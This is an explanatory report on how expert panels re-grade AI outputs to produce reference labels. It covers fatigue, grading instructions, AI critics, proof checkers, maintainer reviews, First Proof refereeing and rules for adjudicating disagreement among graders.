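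Several quick reviews of the same output can sometimes replace a slow one. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which hurried software testers found fewer defects each but more per hour. The experimenters calculated that a group of hurried testers could find about as many defects as an unhurried one with 59% less effort. This works best when testers miss different things. Someone also has to check their reports, because a group raises more false alarms than one person. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of correct outputs, independently of each other, about 14% of correct outputs will get at least one flag.

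### Fatigue over a long session

Experts who grade hundreds of outputs may tire, though the best evidence from medicine is fairly reassuring. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The 360 experts who read them set their own pace and chose when to take breaks. Their ability to detect cancer did not decline across 200 cases read without a break of at least 20 minutes.

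They did recall a smaller share of women for more tests, down from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. For some of the women, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same trend, so easier cases at the end can't explain it.

Norwegian radiologists also became less likely to raise an alarm as they worked through a batch, but they missed more cancers. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, estimated from 2.9 million readings that radiologists detected 88.6% of cancers at the tenth case in a batch and 85.9% at the 150th, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The study counted a miss only if a second radiologist had flagged the cancer, so it left out cancers that both overlooked.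 The English study also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening.

Fatigue may be worse when experts can't control their pace. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six laboratory studies of radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*, performance changed most when readers had to examine 100 chest CT scans with limited time for each. There was no such decline when they read sets of 27 to 50 mammograms.

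People who label text may also start paying less attention as they work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators over seven batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a symptom of fatigue, but a change in the mix of texts could have the same effect. A fully alert annotator labeling texts in random order would average runs of 1.5 labels if three labels were equally common, and about 1.8 if one label accounted for 60% and the others for 20% each.

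The judges in *Can Humans Detect AI?* did not get better or worse during a session, but their choices were close to an even split throughout, so they had little accuracy to lose. For code, the practitioners' guide *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) recommends meetings of one hour, or two hours at most, but this is a rule of thumb rather than a measured limit.

None of this applies directly to expert re-grading. A mammogram takes about a minute to read and rarely shows cancer, while a long proof may take a day to check and often contains an error. An expert could tire partway through a single proof, before reaching the step that matters. Researchers can test for drift by giving experts outputs with known flaws, similar in difficulty, both early and late in the work.

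### When slow review can be the reference

A slow verdict is a good reference only if the reviewer has the documents and knowledge needed to find the flaw. Suppose experts have what they need to find 80% of the flaws in a set of outputs, and every 20 minutes they find half of the findable flaws that remain. After an hour they will have found 70% of all the flaws, and more time can't take them past 80%.

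| Time per output | Share of all flaws found |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 40% |
| 40 minutes | 60% |
| 60 minutes | 70% |
| 80 minutes | 75% |
| 120 minutes | 79% |

After two hours the experts hardly change their verdicts, but they have still missed a fifth of the flaws, perhaps because these involve a source that the experts don't have or a theorem they don't know. When verdicts level off, then, more time of the same kind won't help much, but there may still be flaws that the experts haven't found.

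Extra time must also not make reviewers more likely to be swayed by a persuasive output. A reviewer who rejects an answer at first may read a long defence of it and change their mind. Parrish and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. Each additional ten words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, whether or not that answer was correct.

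In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human consultants who had read a story tried to convince a judge who hadn't. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer succeeded 40% of the time. The experiment didn't compare short and long conversations, so it can't show that more time made the judges easier to deceive. But the judges depended on the consultant for their evidence. A reviewer who spends an extra hour rereading a model's explanation is in a similar position, and would be safer spending that hour on the original source.

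Extra time can help experts catch flaws, but it can also lead them to accept flawed outputs they had rightly rejected. Researchers can measure both effects by planting flaws and asking experts for a provisional verdict before the final one. Suppose experts reject 50 of 100 flawed outputs after ten minutes and 70 after an hour. They could have caught 30 more flaws and reversed ten correct rejections, which researchers would find only by comparing the two verdicts on each output.

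## What the experts are asked to look for

An expert's verdict also depends on what the expert is asked to do. Experts given a holistic instruction make one overall judgement by answering a question such as "Is this answer good?" or "Would you accept it?" Experts given a flaw-seeking instruction are asked to list every error, with its location and severity.

An expert asked only for an overall judgement can stop at a general impression and may miss a flaw in an otherwise strong output. Having to list errors keeps the expert looking, but also encourages them to report things they would have let pass. Some of these are real flaws and others are misreadings or matters of taste, so the false alarm rate usually rises with the catch rate.

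Suppose two panels grade the 700 approved outputs in the running example, of which 160 are flawed.

| Instruction | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flawed outputs failed | Correct outputs failed | Measured false approval share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Would you accept it?" | 60% | 3% | 96 | 16 | 16% |
| "List every error" | 85% | 15% | 136 | 81 | 31% |

The true share of flawed outputs is 22.9%, so the holistic panel understates it and the flaw-seeking panel overstates it. False alarms distort the estimate more when flaws are rare. If only 35 of the 700 outputs were flawed, the flaw-seeking panel would fail about 30 of them and 100 correct ones, and report a share of 19% instead of 5%.

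AI judges show the effect of instructions clearly, because researchers can have the same judge grade the same work under different instructions. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models competition proofs that human experts had already graded. When told to check each step strictly, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many correct ones. With some prompts written only to find errors, a model rejected as many as 37.3% of the correct proofs.

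Strict grading didn't guarantee that a model would find the errors either. Under a prompt called "Extreme Skeptic", one model correctly identified only 108 of 140 known errors. A grader can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, and if the grade is only pass or fail, that rejection would count as finding the error. Asking for a list of errors lets researchers check the reason.

### Marking translation errors one by one

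The best measurements of what happens when people are told to look for flaws come from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators grade translations with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking errors. The translator reads each segment, usually a sentence, in the context of the whole document, highlights every error, and gives it a category (such as mistranslation or grammar) and a severity. If a segment has more than five errors, the translator marks only the five worst.

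A formula then turns the marks into a score, where 0 is perfect. A major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1, except that minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse adds 25. A translation with one mistranslated word and two awkward phrases would usually score 7.

Freitag and colleagues used the scheme to re-grade translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. In the original grading, crowd workers scored each Chinese-to-English segment from 0 to 100, and a mix of researchers and translators did the same for English to German. Freitag's team also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the translations from 0 to 6, without marking errors. The table shows how some of the translations ranked under each method.

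| Translation | WMT score | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, by a human, heavily paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| English to German, by the Tohoku system | 3rd | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| Chinese to English, by a human | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| Chinese to English, by the VolcTrans system | 1st | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, by the THUNLP system | 8th | 1st | 7th | 7th |

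Professionals ranked every human translation, including two that the WMT graders had ranked last, above every machine translation. Professionals had also done this in parts of the earlier dispute over human parity.

The professionals who gave a simple score from 0 to 6 produced almost the same ranking as those who marked errors, so most of the change came from using professionals. The instructions may matter more for the label on a single segment, where the correlation between the two professional methods was only about 0.5. Some of that disagreement must also come from the fact that different people applied the two methods.

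Requiring graders to mark specific errors can prevent some false alarms, because they can't deduct points just for unexpected wording. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers marked the paraphrased translation down because it was less literal.

### Listing errors before giving a score

A later paper, *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), combined the two kinds of instruction. Annotators marked major and minor errors without categorising them, then scored the whole segment from 0 to 100. The method was tested on 12 systems and one human translation from English to German. The scores put 94.9% of pairs of translations in the same order as WMT's original MQM results. A new round of MQM with different professionals did equally well, but the combined method was 32% faster and didn't need annotators with MQM training.

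When the researchers calculated scores from the marked errors instead of using the overall scores, the rankings matched less well. Counting errors has two weaknesses that an overall judgement can avoid. It doubles the penalty for a text that is twice as long with the same density of errors, and it can count one mistake several times. For example, one system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. That verb also required the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked the mistake twice.

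This suggests asking a re-grading panel to list an output's faults before giving a verdict. Making the list forces the experts to search for faults, and a separate verdict lets them pass an output that has only trivial ones.

Even professionals who search for errors miss many the first time, judging by their own later revisions. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Google in which professional translators revised completed MQM annotations without being told who had made them. Translators who unknowingly received their own work deleted about 10% of the errors they had marked and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese to English and 41% for English to German.

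### Critiques that help people find flaws

An AI model can also suggest flaws for people to consider. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked paid workers to write as many criticisms as they could of summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. For half of the tasks, the workers also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that a person had deliberately added. That person later judged whether the workers had found it and whether their other criticisms were valid.

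| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries that workers criticised | 54% | 78% |
| Deliberate flaws that workers found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The workers found many more flaws, and the proportion of valid criticisms hardly changed, so the number of invalid criticisms must have risen too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. If a panel failed every summary that received a criticism, that rise would produce more false alarms. The largest increase was in minor criticisms, so the jump from 54% to 78% doesn't mean that the workers found serious flaws in another quarter of the summaries.

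Two years later, OpenAI tried the method on computer programs. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other programmers, with a median of five years' experience in the language, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did.

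CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more nitpicks, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* defines as small, unhelpful complaints. Programmers who started from its comments and edited them wrote reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's, with fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT reported but more than programmers reported when working alone. The researchers could adjust the length of CriticGPT's reviews, and longer reviews were more likely to include any given bug but also more likely to include a false one.

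One CriticGPT experiment was close to a re-grading study. Researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-graded "flawless" answers without criticisms, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

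The experiment suggests that an AI critic can direct reviewers to the answers most worth grading again. It doesn't show that criticisms made reviewers four times as good at finding flaws, because the 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If those were a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, the reviewers would have downgraded 6% of the total, the same as without help. Some reviewers might also have accepted criticisms that were wrong.

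The best balance between missed flaws and false alarms depends on how people will use the review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer whose instructions can range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing "as many findings as possible". They aimed for comments that maximise

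P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves ten hours, checking a comment takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes four more. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 36% chance of being right. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms when the reviewer is helping to train a model and fewer when it is advising programmers, who might otherwise ignore it. A panel that supplies reference labels has a different aim, because missed bugs and false alarms both distort the measured error rate.

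### Finding an error and confirming it

Another way to limit false alarms is to let one grader propose errors freely and have another decide which are real. This idea is the basis of OSVerify, Nie and colleagues' automated proof checker, which found mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints.

An AI model first divides a proof into parts and subparts. It examines the whole proof and each part in turn, and lists anything that might be wrong. A validator, also an AI model, then considers one proposed error at a time with the full proof available, and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. In the main tests, the validator judged each proposed error 16 times, and the share of "substantial" verdicts became that error's score. The proof's score was the highest of these, and OSVerify rejected the proof if its score passed a threshold.

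Nie and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the model gpt-oss-120b separated bad items from good ones. AUROC is the probability that a random bad item gets a higher rejection score than a random good one. On solutions to First Proof's research problems, the model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors.

These two figures come from different tasks, because a validator can judge every proposed error correctly and still pass a flawed proof if nobody proposed the real flaw. The results for complete solutions are a fairer test. When set to reject no more than 5% of correct solutions, OSVerify rejected 58% of flawed ones, while repeated votes on whole solutions rejected 36%.

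People may gain less than models from dividing the work. A model can judge the same error 16 times without remembering its earlier answers, but a person would remember them. A mathematician may have to understand most of a proof before they can judge one step, so checking a single error could take almost as long as grading the whole proof. Experts often know where such arguments go wrong, so they may also be better at searching for errors than the models Nie and colleagues tested, which were deliberately weak.

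People also sometimes confirm errors that don't exist. Riley and colleagues planted false major errors among the annotations they gave to translators, choosing words that none of three earlier translators had marked. The translators left 12.8% of these unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. One translator left 78.8% unchanged. Such mistakes add up when a grader proposes many errors. If a validator wrongly confirms 2% of false errors, and the grader proposes ten of them for each correct proof, about 18% of the correct proofs will fail.

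*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study of peer review, is the largest study of experts judging individual criticisms. In it, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and AI models wrote the rest. The ratings took 469 hours, about nine and a half minutes per criticism.

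The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Asking in this order separates invented flaws from trivial ones, while a single rating of "unhelpful" would combine them.

Criticisms by GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three judgements, compared with 48.2% for those by the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human and tended to exaggerate minor issues, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers because the researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. A reviewer who submits only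 their five best points should get a better average score than one who submits everything they noticed.

### When an overall judgement finds more

A list of checks can only catch the problems that its author thought of. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such checks with an overall judgement using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives AI models real problems from open-source software projects and runs automated tests on their solutions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and had to decide whether they would accept each one.

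METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code failed at its main task or broke something else, so the tests had missed real bugs. The maintainers rejected other contributions for poor code quality, which the tests were not meant to measure.

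Maintainers can also be inconsistent or too strict. To allow for this, the researchers mixed in human-written solutions they knew to be good, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*. Suppose maintainers accept 80% of the good human solutions and 40% of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The AI solutions then score 40/80, or 50%, relative to the human baseline. METR's estimate of about half is already adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

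The AI models in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human contributors, they could not revise their code after feedback. The result is therefore better evidence of the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer than of what current models can do. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests for one solution, so a different but correct solution may fail.

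Experts who judge an output as a whole can also notice what is missing from it. Suppose an AI model writes a research report in which every sentence is accurate but the main result is left out. An expert looking only for false statements would pass the report, but one judging whether it was good enough to use would probably fail it.

Verdicts on whether a model's output is "good enough to use" are hard to reproduce because the standard may differ between organisations. Asking graders for their reasons as well as an overall verdict makes it easier to tell whether the model made an error or didn't match a local preference.

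### Deciding what counts as serious

A panel that lists errors needs a rule for which ones make an output fail. In the MQM scheme, major errors are real mistakes in translation or grammar, minor errors are smaller imperfections, and neutral marks record personal opinions and carry no penalty. Errors in the same category can differ in severity. Most punctuation errors are minor, but Freitag and colleagues count leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" as major because it changes the meaning.

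Severity also depends on what the output is for. As Nie and colleagues note, a small error may be acceptable in the sketch of a proof but cause a serious accident in a working system. A useful definition of severity therefore specifies a consequence. A panel might fail a program only if some permitted input gives a wrong result, or fail a proof only if repairing it takes a new idea. First Proof used a similar standard, based on whether a solution needed more than minor revisions.

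Experts who work from the same definitions can still differ in strictness. Freitag and colleagues trained their professional translators in the same scheme and gave each about the same amount of work from every system. In Chinese-to-English translation, the most lenient translator's average penalty was still 29% below the mean, and the harshest translator's was 26% above it.

The difference between groups can be much larger. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated WMT's MQM grading on the same translations, their professionals marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original graders had marked 3.37. Each group rated about a third of the errors it marked as major. If errors fell on segments at random, the groups would fail very different shares of the same text.

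| Annotators | Errors per segment | Segments with any error | Segments with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocmi and colleagues' professionals | 0.53 | 41% | 16% |
| WMT's original professionals | 3.37 | 97% | 67% |

Real errors tend to cluster, so the true shares would be lower, but the gap would still be large. Counting only major errors doesn't remove the gap, because stricter annotators also called more errors major. But the two groups ranked the systems in nearly the same order. An error rate from one panel is therefore a poor absolute measure, even if that panel can reliably tell which of two systems is better.

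Nitpicking can still distort a comparison if one model writes longer answers. Suppose experts raise one trivial objection per 1,000 words on average and fail any answer that gets one. They would fail about 26% of correct 300-word answers and 59% of correct 900-word answers. The model with longer answers would look much worse even if both were equally accurate.

Researchers can measure nitpicking by mixing in outputs they know are good, as METR did. A panel that catches all 160 flawed outputs among 700 approved ones, but also fails 108 of the 540 correct ones over trifles, would report a false approval share of 38%. If the same experts also failed 20% of the known good outputs, the researchers would have reason to doubt that figure. They could then read the experts' objections to those outputs and tighten the definition of a serious flaw before the main grading begins.

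## Turning disagreeing grades into one reference label

Experts using the same definition of a serious flaw will still disagree about some outputs, so researchers need an adjudication rule to turn their grades into one verdict. The best rule depends on why the experts disagree.

### Why experts disagree

Sometimes experts disagree because one of them made a mistake. In First Proof's second round, referees constructed an explicit counterexample to a lemma that one AI solution depended on. A referee who had missed the problem would presumably have changed their grade after seeing the counterexample, so experts can usually settle this kind of disagreement by comparing notes.

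Experts may also see the same faults in an output but set different thresholds for failing it. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the February round of First Proof. Google DeepMind tried a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the ten problems, and it produced solutions to six. The team counted a solution as correct if it was "publishable after minor revisions" and asked mathematicians to judge each one.

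| Problem | Experts who accepted the solution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | 2 of 2 |

Three outside specialists in symplectic geometry, the field of problem 8, accepted Aletheia's solution. A mathematician inside the company had reservations, so the team asked more people. In the final count, five of seven experts accepted the solution, and two thought it was incomplete because one step needed more detail. None said the argument contained an error, but most found parts of it vague. Feng and colleagues concluded that the experts agreed about the mathematics and differed over what "minor revisions" meant.

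The task can be ambiguous. Problem 5 used the term "slice filtration", which has both an archaic and a modern meaning. One version of Aletheia used the archaic meaning, and the reviewers classed its solution as a misinterpretation without checking the mathematics further. If one expert had accepted that reading and another had not, they would have been grading the solution against different questions. A vote can't settle that disagreement, so researchers have to clarify the question or withdraw it.

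Finally, experts can work from the same facts, question and standard and still judge differently. Two experienced journalists might disagree about whether an AI model's account of a strike is fair to both sides, even after a long discussion.

Voting works well against slips because experts who make different slips can outvote each other's mistakes. It works less well when experts' thresholds differ, because the result depends on who happens to be on the panel. The seven experts on problem 8 all graded the same proof with the same gap. They could form 35 different panels of three, of which ten would accept the solution unanimously, 20 would accept it by two votes to one, and five would reject it.

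### Majority, unanimity and single objections

If experts make their mistakes independently, researchers can calculate what each voting rule does. Suppose each of three experts misses 15% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct outputs. A majority misses a flaw when at least two of the three miss it:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 6.1%

Suppose three experts grade independently, and each misses the flaw in 15% of flawed outputs and wrongly fails 5% of correct ones. If one objection is enough to fail an output, the panel passes a flawed output only when all three experts miss the flaw, which happens 0.3% of the time (0.15³). But the panel also fails 14.3% of correct outputs (1 − 0.95³), compared with 0.7% under a majority rule.

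The last column of the table applies each rule to the 700 approved outputs in the running example, where the true share is 22.9%.

| An output fails if | Flaws missed | False alarms | Measured false approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single expert objects (no panel) | 15% | 5% | 23.3% |
| At least two of three object | 6.1% | 0.7% | 22.0% |
| Any of three objects | 0.3% | 14.3% | 33.8% |
| All three object | 38.6% | 0.01% | 14.0% |

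The lone expert's estimate is the closest, but only because 24 missed flaws and 27 false alarms nearly cancel out. That expert mislabels about 51 outputs, compared with 14 for the majority. The lone expert does well enough here if researchers need only the overall share, but the majority is much better if they want to use each label to score a rater or test an AI judge.

A unanimity rule can be strict or lenient, depending on whether the experts must all agree to pass an output or to fail it. The first is the single-objection rule, and the second is the most lenient rule in the table. *RMA* (2026), a study of AI agents for research mathematics, requires unanimity for both. At least three mathematicians graded the solutions to each First Proof problem, and a solution counted as correct if all of them accepted it, incorrect if all of them rejected it, and inconclusive otherwise. Under that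 rule, Aletheia's solution to problem 8 would be inconclusive, and the panel in the table would leave about 138 of the 700 outputs without a label.

The single-objection rule is more attractive when mistakes have serious consequences and someone can check each objection. It's also common with AI graders, because researchers can run the same model many times. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) accept a proof only if every run of their checker accepts it. On research-level proofs, one run found 66% of the errors that human referees had identified, and several runs together found 71%. Two independent runs would have found about 88%. Human experts differ from each other more than repeated runs of one model do, but they can also miss the same flaws, and when they do, the calculations above are too optimistic.

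### Calling in a senior expert

When two experts disagree there is no majority, so in many studies a senior expert decides. If the senior expert is as accurate as the other two and grades without seeing their verdicts, the result is identical to a majority vote of three. This takes fewer grades, because the third is needed only when the first two differ. In the running example, the first two experts would disagree on about 41 flawed outputs and 51 correct ones, so the panel would give 1,492 grades instead of 2,100.

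A more accurate senior expert improves the labels only up to a point. If the senior expert misses 5% of flaws, the panel's miss rate falls from 6.1% to 3.5%. Both of the first experts overlooked most of the flaws that are still missed (2.25% of all flaws). Discrepant resolution has the same weakness.

If the senior expert sees the graders' reasons as well as their verdicts, one well-supported objection can rightly outweigh two approvals, because an objection that identifies a false step is easy to confirm. But the verdicts can also anchor the senior expert, so the expert should grade the output before reading them.

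### Discussion until the experts agree

Discussion lets experts correct each other's mistakes, whereas a majority vote removes a mistake only if most graders avoid it. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much discussion can change a reference standard for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. Retinal specialists graded photographs of patients' eyes and then resolved their differences by discussion. The researchers used the agreed grades as the reference and compared them with the majority grades of a group of ophthalmologists, eye doctors with broader practices.

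For moderate or worse disease, the ophthalmologists' majority caught 83.8% of the cases in the specialists' reference and correctly cleared 98.1% of the other images. The majority and the specialists graded 193 images differently. In 36% of these, the majority had missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels). Another 20% involved image artefacts, and 16% involved misclassified haemorrhages. Most of the differences were therefore about what the image showed, which graders can often settle by looking again together.

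The choice of reference also changes how accurate an algorithm appears. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images show moderate or worse disease, and an algorithm grades every image exactly as the specialists did. If researchers used a majority with the error rates above as their reference, they would count 168 of the 200 diseased images as diseased, along with 15 healthy ones. They would conclude that the algorithm caught only 92% of cases and wrongly flagged 4% of healthy images, although all of these apparent errors would be mistakes in the reference.

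Krause and colleagues also used a small set of adjudicated grades to tune their own algorithm. Its AUROC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.934 to 0.986, but they had also switched to higher-resolution images, so the adjudicated grades can't account for all of the improvement. The comparison between the two references has a similar weakness, because the specialists and the ophthalmologists differed in training as well as in how they combined their grades. The study is good evidence that a majority vote among qualified doctors can miss many cases, but it doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

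Discussion also takes time that a study may not have. At the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students, at least two jurors grade each contestant's paper and settle most discrepancies in person. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), jurors graded AI solutions to the same problems using the same marking schemes, and a spreadsheet highlighted differences between their grades. But they worked remotely in the week after the contest, with one to three volunteers per problem. When a problem had only one juror, there was no second grade to compare, so a grading mistake that other jurors would have corrected for a student could remain in an AI model's score. That makes small differences between the students' and models' scores hard to interpret.

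Consensus can also hide how the experts reached it. If three experts first give two passes and one fail, then all agree on a pass, the dissenter may have learned something or may have given up. The original grades and the dissenter's reasons can help researchers tell which.

### First Proof's editors

In First Proof's second round, in June 2026, referees advised and editors decided, as at a mathematics journal. The organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and received 39 solutions, because one system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons. They recruited 30 referees, three for each problem. Each solution was graded by two or three of its problem's referees, depending on how intricate the editors expected it to be.

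The referees met at Harvard for two days to grade the anonymised solutions. They could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, but had to make their own judgements. Each gave one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreements are about style |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to fix |
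| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable |

The boundary between minor and major revisions matters most because it decides whether a solution passes. When some referees asked where it lay, Abouzaid and colleagues told them to imagine that a mathematician with the relevant knowledge had corrected the error. A referee confident enough not to need to see the correction should ask for minor revisions, and otherwise for major ones. This test is more precise than "serious" or "minor" because the referee has to predict a specific event, but referees could still differ in how confident they needed to be.

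The editors also ruled that a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution could not be graded below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. They then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
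| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The 17 passing solutions were mathematically sound or nearly so, but some were far from publishable. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 was among those that copied from an earlier paper without citing it, which would probably have led a journal to reject a human author's paper immediately. The referees agreed that the UCLA system's solution to problem 7 was correct but below publication standards. Both solutions received "minor revisions", which would mislead anyone who took it to mean "almost ready for a journal".

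The referees' main recorded dispute concerned submission 8A, ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about matroids, abstract structures that generalise independence in geometry and algebra. The proof relied on a statement that ProofCouncil presented as a known fact, citing two papers. One proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it. They came up with some ideas but agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

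The referees debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it. The referees agreed about the gap in the proof but not about which grade the solution should get. If "major revisions" means the strategy needs significant work and "reject" means it is not clearly salvageable, a proof that depends on a plausible but unproved statement fits both descriptions. The dispute doesn't affect a pass-or-fail label, because both grades count as failing, but it would matter to a researcher who gave partial credit for major revisions.

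An editorial verdict lets editors weigh the reasons behind each grade. But outsiders can't reproduce it by applying a formula, and a different board might decide borderline cases differently. First Proof partly made up for this by publishing the referees' reports and the editors' reasoning, so others can apply their own rule to the same grades.

### A score and a pass mark

For the third round, in October 2026, First Proof replaced the four grades with numbers. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) says that referees scored each solution separately for correctness, exposition (how clearly it is written) and attribution (whether it credits earlier work), without knowing which system had written it. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), two or three referees graded each submission, correctness scores ran from −1 to 1,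 and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct.

| System | Solutions counted as correct, out of ten problems |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

Negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Siege, a tool from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the ten problems, scoring zero on each, and solved three of the five it attempted.

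A solution can pass even if one of its referees is undecided. If its score is the plain average of the referees' marks, two marks of 1 and one of 0 give 0.67, which is a pass, while two marks of 1 and one of −1 give 0.33, which is a fail. A referee who is convinced that a solution is wrong can therefore fail it even if the other two are convinced that it is right. With only two referees, marks of 1 and 0 average exactly 0.5, so a solution can pass with half of its panel undecided.

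The pass mark also reflects only correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were correct but only four had adequate citations, so at least three correct solutions lacked them. ProofCouncil had nine correct solutions and seven with adequate citations, so at least two of its correct solutions lacked them too. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

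Separate scores make this easy to see, whereas the June grades combined errors and missing citations under "minor revisions". Separate scores also remove one cause of disagreement, since referees no longer have to decide how much a missing citation should count against a correct proof. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach for research claims in general, because evidence that a proof is correct doesn't show that the result is new or properly credited.

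### Giving more weight to reliable experts

A majority vote counts every expert equally, even if one is much more accurate than the others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each grader's accuracy and the true labels at the same time, without an answer key. The method works because accurate graders tend to agree with each other more often than careless ones do.

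Suppose experts A, B and C each grade the same 250 outputs as flawed or correct. The researchers start by giving each output its majority label, so 90 are labeled flawed and 160 correct.

| A's grade | B's and C's grades | Outputs | Majority label | Chance of a flaw after one round | Final chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Both fail | 33 | Flawed | 99% | 98% |
| Fail | One fails | 48 | Flawed | 84% | 90% |
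| Fail | Both pass | 24 | Correct | 25% | 60% |
| Pass | Both fail | 9 | Flawed | 61% | 40% |
| Pass | One fails | 48 | Correct | 9% | 10% |
| Pass | Both pass | 88 | Correct | 1% | 2% |

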